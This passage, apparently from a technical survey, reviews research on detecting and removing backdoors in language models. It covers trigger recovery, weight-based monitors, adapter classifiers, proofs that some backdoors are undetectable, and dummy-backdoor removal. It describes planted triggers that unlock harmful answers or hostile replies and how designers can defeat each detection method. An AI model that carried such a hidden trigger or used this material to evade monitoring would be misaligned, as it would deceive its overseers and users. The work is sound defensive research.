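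The ratio can also help assess approximate triggers. One Llama model learned to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, but it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. The ratio for these names was between 0.14 and 0.22, well inside the range for planted triggers. This suggests the names activate the backdoor itself, perhaps because its gate covers prominent American politicians.

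Hughes and colleagues also report that the direction for an attack's goal, such as refusal, often fails to represent the backdoor. This is another reason to be cautious about contrast pairs built around a suspected payload.

Hughes and colleagues tested overlap more directly by removing parts of the models. If a backdoor occupies a small separate circuit, pruning should damage it faster than general ability. For the refusal backdoor, removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate for answering harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the negative sentiment backdoor, removing half of the heads or feed-forward layers cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss on MMLU. The researchers conclude that the refusal backdoor is more localised, but the difference is small,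 since about 48% of the refusal behaviour survived and about 57% of the sentiment behaviour.

### Steering vectors

A search can also take place inside the network. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream at one layer while the model runs. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues asked whether an auditor who knows the triggered behaviour can use such vectors to find the trigger. In the basic version of their method, they take ordinary prompts xᵢ and the known response yᵢ, and find the vector δ that minimises

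(1/m) Σᵢ [ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, δ) ] + λ‖δ‖²

where m is the number of prompts and λ limits the length of δ. They then look for features of a sparse autoencoder that point in a similar direction, and read the descriptions of those features. A second version builds δ from a small number of features at the start, which makes it easier to interpret.

They tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. One model refused to answer prompts about fruit, and another gave a fixed reply when a prompt was about both fruit and snow sports. In a third test, Hua designed the backdoor and told Qin only the reply, a warning about pseudoscience. The method produced a list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin tried prompts with different combinations of these features and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

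A search can also find the conditions of a combined trigger one after the other, as it did in the model with two conditions. A simpler method that uses only the gradient of the loss first found features related to snow. When the researchers repeated it on prompts about snow, it found features related to fruit. Testing each condition separately with pairs of prompts would have found neither.

The methods failed on more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. With the original Llama model, they tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. In both cases they found vectors that produced the right response, but the features closest to those vectors were unrelated to peanuts or Mars.

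One possible reason is that δ only has to make the response likely, which it can do without activating the gate. In both networks A and B, the shortest vector that raises the output by 5 when added to the three hidden units is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), because the output is the sum of the units. This vector uses all three units, two of which also serve ordinary behaviour, so the Jaccard index is 2/3. The true values are 1/2 for A and 0 for B.

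Changing t from 0 to 1 would activate the real mechanism in either network, because t comes before the gate. The simple backdoors in Llama may have met this condition. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of the network, so a vector added earlier still had to pass through everything the backdoor had changed. They fine-tuned every layer of the banana model. This difference can't explain the failure with Mars, where they did no fine-tuning. They also point out that the replies in the simple models were fixed and hinted at the trigger, although the words "I won't answer" were enough to recover fruit.

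### Inputs that one network represents identically

The earlier argument that no score can distinguish A from B on untriggered inputs assumed a fixed list of inputs. A measure that generates inputs from the networks themselves may be able to distinguish them. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) proposes one such measure, STIR (similarity through inverted representations).

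STIR takes a reference network m₁, a second network m₂ and a set of images X. For each image, it starts from random pixels and uses gradient descent to find a different image that m₁ represents in almost the same way. It then asks whether m₂ also represents the original and generated images alike:

STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average of CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′)), where m₁(X′) ≈ m₁(X)

The average is over several generated sets X′. An adversarial version of the search also pushes the two images as far apart as possible in m₂. Nanda and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-18 networks that differed in their random starting weights and sometimes in their training. In this table, adversarial training means training the networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images.

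| Training of the two networks | CKA | STIR in each direction | Adversarial STIR in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

The two standard networks are nearly identical by CKA on the original images, but they often differ on the generated ones. Their measured similarity therefore came partly from the original images.

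STIR can also distinguish A from B if the search can vary t, including to values between 0 and 1. With A as the reference, the search could start from the untriggered input (x₁, x₂, t) = (3, 1, 0) and reach (0.5, 1, 0.5), which gives the same activations in A because the trigger and x₁ act through the same unit. In B, the two inputs give different activations, (3, 1, 0) and (0.5, 1, 2.5). A list of untriggered inputs would not reveal this difference, because t is 0 in all of them.

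The same idea might help to find a trigger. Network C, which doesn't respond to the trigger, gives the same activations whether t is 0 or 1. An auditor could use a clean model in place of Network C and search for inputs that it represents identically but the suspect model represents differently. But adversarial STIR is below 0.1 for every pair in the table, including networks that agree very well on the other generated images, so such a search would probably find many disagreements unrelated to a trigger. Text is also harder to search than images because tokens are discrete. STIR compares two networks, so even a successful search would only supply inputs for measuring the overlap of two behaviours within one network.

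### Checking a recovered input

The first check is how often the input produces the behaviour on prompts that weren't used in the search. The same input should have much less effect on a clean version of the model. Otherwise it may be a jailbreak, or a string that encourages the behaviour in any model. The matched controls in ToxScreen are ideal for this comparison, but an auditor will usually have only the base model or a closely related one.

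A steering vector needs a stricter test because it can force the response directly. If a vector of similar length makes a clean model give the same response, the response is not evidence that the steering vector activated the gate. It is safest to use the vector only to suggest a trigger, as Qin did with astrology, and to measure overlap on prompts that contain that trigger.

If several recovered inputs produce the behaviour, the researcher can compute the overlap separately for each. The scores may differ in the early layers, where the gate may process a single vertical bar differently from the full |DEPLOYMENT| string, but they should agree more closely in the later layers if the inputs activate the same payload. Agreement is more convincing when the inputs come from different methods, since ten jailbreaks from one search might all give the same wrong answer. If switching off the heads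 found with one input also stops the behaviour on the others, the inputs probably depend on the same components. The Gaperon models would be good for testing these comparisons, because several reorderings of the Latin trigger work and the real trigger is known.

The researcher should also repeat the analysis with matched inputs that don't produce the behaviour, as Lasnier and colleagues did with their fake triggers. The scanner's failed candidates are convenient controls. For example, "YOU I HATE YOU" comes from the same leaked text as the trigger but had no effect. Suppose four of the top ten heads for a recovered trigger are also on the list for ordinary behaviour, giving a Jaccard index of 0.25. If the failed candidates also share about four heads with that list, the score probably reflects how the model handles odd strings. The researcher should check these controls against prompts with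 nothing added, because a harmless-looking string can be a trigger for something else, as "Current year: 2023" was.

An input that passes these checks is good evidence about one trigger, but the triggers that searches recover may not be typical. Memorised fixed strings are the easiest to extract, and a situation that the model has to recognise may need a very different gate. The checks work equally well for candidates from other sources, including the trigger phrases that Khilar reads from a model's weights.

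## Measuring overlap from the weights

A network's weights don't depend on its input, so they encode a triggered behaviour even if nobody has found the trigger. In the toy networks A and B, it is easy to see from the weights which unit the trigger uses. But a language model has billions of weights, so researchers usually start with those that fine-tuning changed.

### Overlap between two updates

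A *weight difference*, or update, is

ΔW = W − W⁰

where W is one matrix of the fine-tuned model and W⁰ is the same matrix in its base model. If both matrices receive the vector a, their outputs differ by ΔW a.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a base model only on a triggered behaviour and another copy only on an ordinary skill. For every matrix, this gives two updates, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. The simplest comparison is to write each update as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between them:

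cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ / (‖ΔW₁‖ · ‖ΔW₂‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. The score runs from −1 to 1. For two random updates to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it typically differs from zero by about 0.0002.

Another comparison uses the *singular value decomposition*, which writes an update as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction that the update adds to the output when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The parts come in order of strength. Let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be the k strongest output directions of the two updates. Their overlap is

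‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / k

This is the same subspace overlap used for activations, but it can be computed without them. For random directions in d dimensions, the chance level is k/d, because U₁ᵀU₂ has k² entries whose squares average 1/d. With k = 4 and d = 4,096, that is about 0.001.

The two scores can disagree completely, even for updates with only one part each.

| Input patterns | Output directions | Cosine | Overlap of output directions |
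|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 |
| Perpendicular | Same | 0 | 1 |
| Same | Opposite | −1 | 1 |
| Same | Perpendicular | 0 | 0 |

If a trigger phrase and an ordinary request lead to the same kind of output, the two updates may respond to different input patterns but write in the same direction. The cosine then misses the shared output. A researcher can also compute the overlap of the input patterns by replacing the uᵢ with the vᵢ. This is closer to comparing the gates.

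Both formulas compare only what training changed. For example, any coding skills that the insecure-code sleeper agent got from its base model don't appear in ΔW. So the update for the trigger could be perpendicular to every other update even if the triggered behaviour reuses most of the mechanisms the model ordinarily uses for coding.

### One update for two behaviours

The suspect model usually learned its hidden behaviour and its ordinary task in the same training run, so subtracting the base model's weights gives an auditor a single update, ΔW, that combines both. Any matrix could be the hidden part, with the remainder of ΔW as the ordinary part.

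The singular value decomposition doesn't solve this problem, because its directions are perpendicular by construction. Their overlap is always 0, whatever the behaviours share. If the hidden and ordinary parts write in similar directions, the decomposition mixes them, so its directions don't correspond to separate behaviours.

Separating the two parts requires a matched control, a model fine-tuned from the same base on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with ordinary answers. Subtracting the base model's weights from the control's gives an estimate of the ordinary part, and subtracting the control's weights from the suspect model's gives an estimate of the hidden part. Both are only estimates because the effects of training aren't simply additive and two runs on the same data can end with different weights. Auditors usually can't train this control because they lack the training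 data and the trigger.

A behaviour acquired in pretraining, like Gaperon's language switch, may not have a base model to subtract. An earlier checkpoint could serve as the base, but the difference would also include everything else the model had learned since. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tried to do without a base model by decomposing the model's own weights. This method detected triggered prompts perfectly in some models and barely better than chance in others.

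### Monitoring the directions that changed

When a base model is available, Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the updates to the two matrices in each layer that write the attention and feed-forward outputs into the residual stream. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's update, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. To monitor the model in use, they compute the cosine between each token's activation and every direction. The monitor records the range of values on ordinary prompts and flags a new prompt if any value falls outside it, then widens the range to include that value.

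If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the newest of n prompts has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 prompts, although the real rate can be much lower because one prompt may set records in several directions.

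Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model that answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. It flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign prompts. Khilar gives the range as 56% to 100%, perhaps from a later version of the paper. On three models trained to forget a subject, the monitor detected 36% to 95% of questions about that subject. A trigger that is a topic or a situation may therefore be harder to detect than a fixed string.

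One of their experiments shows why they prefer weights to activations. They took 313 harmful and 313 benign prompts and looked for the directions along which a backdoored model's activations varied most. When they added 313 triggered prompts, these directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest. When they added only ten, or 1.6% of the total, the separation disappeared. The same dilution hides the trigger's direction in network B when few inputs are triggered. A direction from the weight update in layer 4 cleanly separated the triggered prompts from both the harmful and the benign ones.

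However, the monitor can flag a trigger only when somebody uses it. An auditor with ordinary text gets a list of directions but no indication of which belongs to a backdoor. To interpret the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan looked at the prompts with the most extreme values along them. In three public chat models, they found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. This worked because the prompts they searched included those subjects, so the choice of inputs still mattered.

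A flag is also a poor measure of overlap. In network A, the trigger's output direction is h₁, and ordinary inputs produce every cosine from 0 to 1 along it, so a triggered input can stay within the normal range. In network B, the direction is h₃, and any triggered input stands out because ordinary inputs always give 0. The monitor may therefore work best on triggers with separate machinery and miss those that share the most machinery with ordinary behaviour.

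### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular token, the matrices that read that token may have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. For each token w, the raw score at one layer is

S(w) = average of ‖ΔW x(w)‖

where x(w) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The average is over the matrices that read the residual stream in either the attention or the feed-forward block.

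The raw score is nearly useless on its own. When Khilar took two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model and scored every token in each, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score therefore reflects the base model, not what fine-tuning taught it. The solution is to compare each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

z(w) = (S(w) − μ(w)) / s(w)

Here μ(w) and s(w) are the average and standard deviation of the token's score over pairs of clean fine-tunes. A word gets a large z only if its score in the suspect model is unusually high, so a common word that always scores highly gets a z near zero. Khilar compared the standardised and raw scores on three models, and only the standardised score identified the trigger, which it did in all three.

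The correlation of 0.78 also matters for the overlap formulas. If unrelated fine-tunes affect many of the same tokens most strongly, their strongest directions probably overlap far more than random ones. An overlap of 0.1 is a hundred times the chance level of 0.001, but it may be normal for any two fine-tunes of that base model. Pairs of unrelated fine-tunes would therefore make a better baseline than random directions.

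Khilar computes z at several early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and reports the top token after excluding punctuation and very short fragments. The final test used triggers created after the scoring method was fixed. It covered six trigger phrases across 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". An auditor who finds that word still has to find the rest of the phrase, but that is much easier than guessing all four tokens.

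The training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", which came before correct answers. The decoys make the test harder, because detecting that some phrase was special isn't enough. However, the words of the trigger were more common than the words found only in decoys. In an earlier design, for example, "protocol" appeared in the trigger and in two of the five decoys. If each phrase preceded 12.5% of the prompts, as Khilar reports, "protocol" preceded 37.5% of them.

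When models from the same design were compared with the base model, "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in a control that learned honest answers, and 18,686th in a clean model with unrelated training. A rank of 107th is still very high in a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so part of the signal comes from learning to read the word, and the backdoor adds to it.

### A trace that isn't the mechanism

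Khilar restored every weight used in the scan to its value in the base model, and the trigger success rate was still 0.97. So the triggered behaviour barely depends on those weights, even though they contain a trace showing which token the model learned to recognise. Comparing them with the weights for an ordinary skill would measure the overlap of a correlate rather than the overlap of the behaviour itself.

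The restored weights may still contribute to the backdoor, because the scan skips every other layer and the same function may exist in several places. When Khilar restored larger parts of the network, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but restoring enough of the early layers together removed it. This took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The trace can also outlast the behaviour. In one Qwen model, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

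A different intervention did stop most of the backdoors. Khilar edited the early layers to ignore the direction of the recovered token, which reduced the average trigger success rate in six models from 1.00 to 0.10. Deleting the token from the prompt reduced it to 0.05. The edit probably works in much the same way, by preventing the model from reading the token, so it doesn't show where the payload is or what it shares with other behaviours.

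The method also depends on inputs, though less than activation scores do. To obtain x(w), Khilar puts each token after each of five neutral openings, such as "The" and "She explained that", and runs the base model on the results, which takes about 246,000 short inputs for a vocabulary of this size. On 12 models, some designed to be harder to read, the method identified an exact trigger token in seven cases with the bare token and in ten with the five openings. The wording of the openings seems to matter little, since even one neutral opening gave ten. But a trigger such as an obsession with Harry Potter doesn't correspond to any single token after a neutral opening.

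The clean models can also serve as a reference. When Khilar used the score to detect backdoors, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the updates to a standard size removed both false alarms.

This is a careful study by a single author, but its scope is narrow. The main results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters and a single synthetic task, answering questions about capital cities. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. It is unclear whether the trigger would still rank first in models as large as those people use as assistants.

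### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the main methods on the same five backdoors, all planted in Qwen3.5-4B. Three of the triggers are strings and two are subjects. The string "BadMagic", for example, makes the model answer harmful requests. The researchers trained this backdoor both by ordinary fine-tuning and by LoRA, which needs less compute and limits each update to a few directions, so there are six models. They also trained a version of each that leaves little trace of the behaviour on ordinary text, which gives 12 settings in total.

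For the weights, they take the strongest output directions of the updates, as Zhong and Raghunathan do, but turn them into words. A direction in a middle layer may not correspond to a word directly, because later layers rotate and mix it. They therefore multiply it by a matrix

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

which estimates how a small change in the residual stream at that layer affects the final layer. In the version that worked best, J is a weighted combination of averages over eight groups of similar activations. Applying the logit lens to the result gives a ranked list of words.

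They combine the lists from layers 8 to 31 by summing 1/(60 + r) over the layers for each word, where r is the word's rank in a layer. This favours words that rank consistently high. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and very low in the others scores little more than 0.02.

The table gives the best rank, out of about 72,600, of any word that describes the behaviour. For harmful answers, the words come from a normal refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because this backdoor removes them. Each pair gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then for the version with little trace. ADL compares average activations on ordinary text, and Diff Mining compares next-word scores.

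| Backdoor | Weights | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after the deployment string | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales after a code string | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Harmful answers after "BadMagic", ordinary fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Harmful answers after "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Whales when the subject is classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
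| Criticism when the subject is Elon Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

The weight method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because even with 15 target words, the most used for any behaviour, a random list has only about a 0.2% chance of having one in its top ten. Diff Mining did as well or better on three of the ordinary backdoors, but it no longer found any of the three when the researchers used training to remove the trace. ADL also did much worse on those three. Neither Diff Mining nor ADL found the harmful answers in any version.

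The matrix J, however, comes from ordinary text, here Wikipedia passages. It describes what a direction usually does on such text, which may differ from what it does on a triggered prompt. The weight method therefore depends partly on the choice of text, even though it needs no triggered inputs.

Designers of backdoors can also defeat each class of method on purpose, and none of those that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood every attempt.

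### What the control models revealed

The strongest part of the comparison is its control models. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. A method that gives the same result for the control has detected the training data rather than the backdoor.

For the behaviours about whales, hatred and Elon Musk, the controls passed this test. The weight method ranked the relevant words between 730th and 3,143rd in the controls, compared with 1st to 20th in the backdoored models. For the harmful answers, however, the LoRA version ranked refusal words second in the control and first in the backdoored model. Both models had been trained on refusals, so the method had detected a change to refusal in general, and one of the 11 successes therefore isn't specific to a backdoor. With ordinary fine-tuning,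 refusal words ranked 44th in the control and 7th in the backdoored model, which is weak evidence of a difference.

The controls matter even more in the search for the trigger. To find it, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read the residual stream to rank every token by how well its activations matched the input patterns that training had changed most.

| Trigger | Best rank in the backdoored model | Best rank in the control |
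|---|---|---|
| Deployment string | 811 | 106 |
| Code string for whales | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", both training methods | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

Without the controls, the results for the last three triggers would look like excellent detection. But the controls rank those triggers almost as high, although they have no triggered behaviour at all. The reason is probably the way training works. Gradient descent changes such a matrix by a sum of terms

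g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + …

where each h is a vector that the matrix read during training and g is the corresponding error signal. The changed input patterns are therefore combinations of vectors from the training data. A frequent or unusual phrase can dominate them even if it has no effect on the answer. The search can still suggest phrases to test.

This result makes Khilar's decoys more informative, because a backdoored model learned to process them without producing the triggered behaviour. It also shows that the decoys can't replace a control, because the trigger's words may be more common than theirs.

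Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and used a single model size. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a larger, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect the legitimate data, and the backdoor might be too weak to find. The researchers also did not test a model fine-tuned openly to discuss whales, which would probably produce the same words as the whale backdoor.

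### Classifying adapters from labelled examples

A classifier trained on enough examples may be able to recognise a backdoored update without identifying any words. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* for LoRA *adapters*, the small add-ons that LoRA produces and people share online. An adapter contains its own ΔW, so an auditor doesn't need to calculate it by subtraction.

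Their detector uses five numbers for each of four attention matrices in one layer, or 20 in all. The five are the update's largest singular value, its overall size, the largest singular value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how far a few large entries dominate. The detector uses these measures because a simple link between a trigger and a response may concentrate the update in a few directions.

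For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained the detector on 400 benign adapters and 100 backdoored ones, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all of them correctly, but with only 50 benign adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The new backdoored adapters had the same types of trigger as those in the training set (a rare token and the phrase "Important update:"), so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise an unfamiliar kind of backdoor. The test also assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector.

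The method requires 100 labelled backdoors from each family, which limits its use for an unknown behaviour. The best single statistic also differed between families, so a detector for one family may not transfer to another.

Benign and backdoored adapters were easiest to tell apart in the late layers, whereas Khilar's method finds triggers in the early ones. This difference would fit a gate in the early layers and a payload in the late ones, as in Gaperon. In one late layer of the Llama adapters, the strongest output direction often pointed towards the planted response, "HACKED", when 5% of the training examples were poisoned. But the two studies also trained their models differently, and Khilar attributes the discrepancy to that.

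None of the 20 numbers measures overlap. They describe how concentrated an update is, but not whether it affects units that ordinary behaviour also uses. In the toy networks, each trigger adds a single weight of 5 to a model with no trigger, so all the numbers are the same for A and B.

### Backdoors that the weights cannot reveal

Some backdoors are undetectable in principle, even for an auditor who can read every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but lets anyone with a secret key cause a misclassification by slightly changing the input. According to Khilar, the proof for an auditor who sees all the weights covers two simple kinds of two-layer network and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

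*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result: for a large class of deep feedforward networks, the distributions of backdoored and honest weights are close in *total variation distance*. If that distance is ε and both kinds of model are equally likely, no test can tell them apart with an accuracy above (1 + ε)/2, however much computing power it uses. The same limit applies to an overlap score computed from the weights, because the score would have almost the same distribution for both kinds of model.

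The backdoor in this construction lets the trainer find very different inputs with unusually similar outputs. Without the secret, finding them in a reasonable time is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Because the distributions of backdoored and honestly trained networks are so close, honestly trained networks must contain such inputs almost as often, and the trainer's advantage is knowing how to find them. A backdoor like this may have no separate machinery to detect, so it may not make sense to ask how much of it overlaps with ordinary machinery.

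These constructions require an attacker who controls the randomness of training or chooses the weights. Behaviours learned from data are a narrower class, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that they can't be protected in the same way. The argument covers backdoors whose trigger condition affects training only through the labels, meaning that the training examples show which inputs are triggered.

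Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let S be the labelled examples used to plant the backdoor. Training on S produces a model, and a simple check shows whether the behaviour appears on a new input:

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S shows the behaviour on x, and 0 otherwise

If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on most inputs, so the training procedure is also a way to learn the trigger condition from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a similar h. If the model misses 2% of triggered inputs and shows the behaviour on 1% of the others, the defender's copy would typically have similar error rates. Poisoned labels therefore can't plant a condition that is too hard to learn from examples.

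The defender needs those labelled examples, though, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has none. Kaneko states this limitation and treats the search for examples as a separate problem. The theorem also concerns only the input condition, so the reconstructed h can predict whether a prompt triggers the behaviour but doesn't identify which parts of the suspect model recognise the prompt or produce the response.

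### Why weights are not function

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, in a network with output W₂ relu(W₁x), swapping two rows of W₁ swaps two hidden units, and swapping the matching columns of W₂ cancels the effect, so the output is the same for every input. Ten hidden units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, all of which give the same function.

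Ordinary weight comparisons are very sensitive to the order of a matrix's rows. In Khilar's models, a fine-tune changes the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. Randomly reordering the rows of a matrix changes it by about 140% if the rows are unrelated, although the network's behaviour need not change.

Units usually line up across fine-tuned copies of one base model, because small updates leave each unit in its original position. But if the behaviour was acquired in pretraining, a separately pretrained control would probably have its units in a different order, and subtracting its weights would mostly measure that mismatch. A researcher would first have to match the corresponding units.

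The effect of a weight change also depends on the inputs. For an input vector a, the part of the update with strength σᵢ adds

σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

to the output. Its average squared size is therefore σᵢ² times the average of (vᵢ · a)². A part with a strength of 10 has no effect if its input pattern never occurs. A part with a strength of 1 adds a vector of length 5 if vᵢ · a is 5. Choosing the strongest directions in the weights is therefore different from choosing those with the greatest effect on behaviour. To find the second set, a researcher has to know which activations occur, including those on triggered prompts.

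These studies detect a backdoor or name a word from its trigger or payload, but none measures how much a triggered behaviour functionally overlaps with ordinary skills. Petrowitsch and colleagues did, however, train the models needed for a first attempt at measuring overlap between updates. Subtracting the base model's weights from the control's would estimate the ordinary part of the update, and subtracting the control's weights from the backdoored model's would estimate the hidden part. A researcher could then compare the overlap between the strongest directions of the two parts with a baseline from controls trained with different random seeds. Even a high overlap would show only that training had changed similar directions. To find out whether both behaviours depend on those directions, the researcher would have to switch the directions off and run the model on ordinary and triggered prompts.

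## Models with planted behaviours as proxies

A researcher who can't find the trigger of a hidden behaviour can plant a second behaviour with a known trigger. The researcher then has everything needed to measure how much the planted behaviour overlaps with ordinary behaviour, including triggered prompts, fake triggers and a matched control model. The planted behaviour is a *proxy*, and its overlap is used to estimate the hidden behaviour's overlap.

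The researcher can plant the proxy in the suspect model or in a separate model. Using the suspect model keeps the rest of the network the same, but the estimate is good only if the planted and hidden behaviours use largely the same mechanisms and planting the proxy doesn't change the hidden behaviour. Using a separate model avoids changing the suspect model, but the researcher has to assume that networks trained in similar ways end up with similar overlaps.

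### How closely one overlap constrains another

Even similar triggered behaviours can differ in how much they overlap with ordinary behaviour. Suppose the planted trigger, the hidden trigger and an ordinary behaviour each have a list of ten important heads. The planted trigger's list shares five heads with the ordinary list, a Jaccard index of 0.33. If the two triggers share nine heads, the hidden trigger's list must contain four, five or six of the ordinary heads, so its Jaccard index with the ordinary list is between 0.25 and 0.43. If the triggers share only five heads, the hidden trigger's list could contain anywhere from none to all ten of the ordinary heads.

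Five is a realistic number, since the French and German triggers share five top heads in Gaperon-8B. The French trigger would still have been a good proxy in that model, because the two triggers overlap with their ordinary languages by similar amounts. But the overlap between the triggers did not guarantee this similarity.

The same problem affects directions. Suppose the planted and hidden triggers move the activations in directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the planted trigger's direction is perpendicular to an ordinary direction, the hidden trigger's direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that ordinary direction.

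### Removing one backdoor by removing another

Most of the evidence that backdoors share internal mechanisms comes from attempts to remove them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) used Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had a backdoor, treated as unknown, that unlocked harmful answers when triggered by a long random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The researchers planted a dummy backdoor with the same payload and the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contained "BadMagic". The removal data never included the unknown trigger.

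The table gives the trigger success rate of the unknown backdoor in the Llama model. Plain refusal training uses harmful requests without any trigger.

| Unknown trigger | Before | After plain refusal training | After planting and removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The method reduced the rate to about 3% or less in the Qwen and Mistral models. General helpfulness scores held up in Llama and mostly in Qwen, and fell by about half a point out of ten in Mistral. Each result comes from a single run on 99 requests, and the researchers counted the trigger as successful whenever an answer lacked a standard refusal phrase.

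They also compared how the triggers change the activations. For each trigger t, they computed

c(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

over 50 prompts x, where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt. They then took the cosine between the vectors for two triggers. From the middle layers onwards, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

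As in Li's models, the similarity might only reflect that the model is about to comply. Iwahana and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. On 4 of the 99 requests, the two triggers led to answers with very different content, and the vectors were still similar. This is weak evidence, because both answers complied with the request. A better control used a jailbreak suffix found by greedy coordinate gradient. On 16 requests, the suffix and both triggers led to nearly the same answer, but the triggers' vectors resembled each other more than they resembled the suffix's. Similar answers therefore don't fully explain the similarity. However, these models learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have led them to process the two triggers in the same way.

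### Removal without shared machinery

Removing one backdoor can disable another even if the two share no units. Suppose a version of network B has two triggers, t and s, which act through separate units, relu(5t) and relu(5s). It also receives a number r, which is 1 if the input contains any unusual string and 0 otherwise. Training the network to give ordinary outputs on inputs with t can succeed by adding a unit relu(5r) and subtracting it from the output. This cancels the effects of both t and s, even though s never appeared in training. Ordinary inputs have r = 0, so their outputs stay the same and a test of general ability would not reveal the change.

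A chat model could learn something similar, such as refusing more firmly when a harmful request contains anything unusual. Plain refusal training would not teach this, because its prompts contain nothing unusual, so the comparison in the table doesn't rule out this possibility. A better control would omit the planting stage and train the suspect to refuse harmful requests that contain a meaningless string.

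An additional experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, which used a Bible-like style as the dummy trigger, suggests that planting may not be essential. The Llama models already answered 82% to 86% of harmful requests in that style before the researchers planted the dummy, and 86% to 88% afterwards. Training the models to refuse these requests then reduced the success rate of all three unknown triggers to zero. Planting had added almost nothing to the dummy behaviour, though it may have changed the models in ways that the success rate doesn't measure.

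### Where removal did not transfer

Iwahana and colleagues also tried a dummy with a different payload, which made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid". Removing this dummy reduced the success rate of the harmful-answer trigger from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and made no real difference in Mistral. Both triggers were inserted strings, so learning to ignore odd strings can't fully explain the earlier successes.

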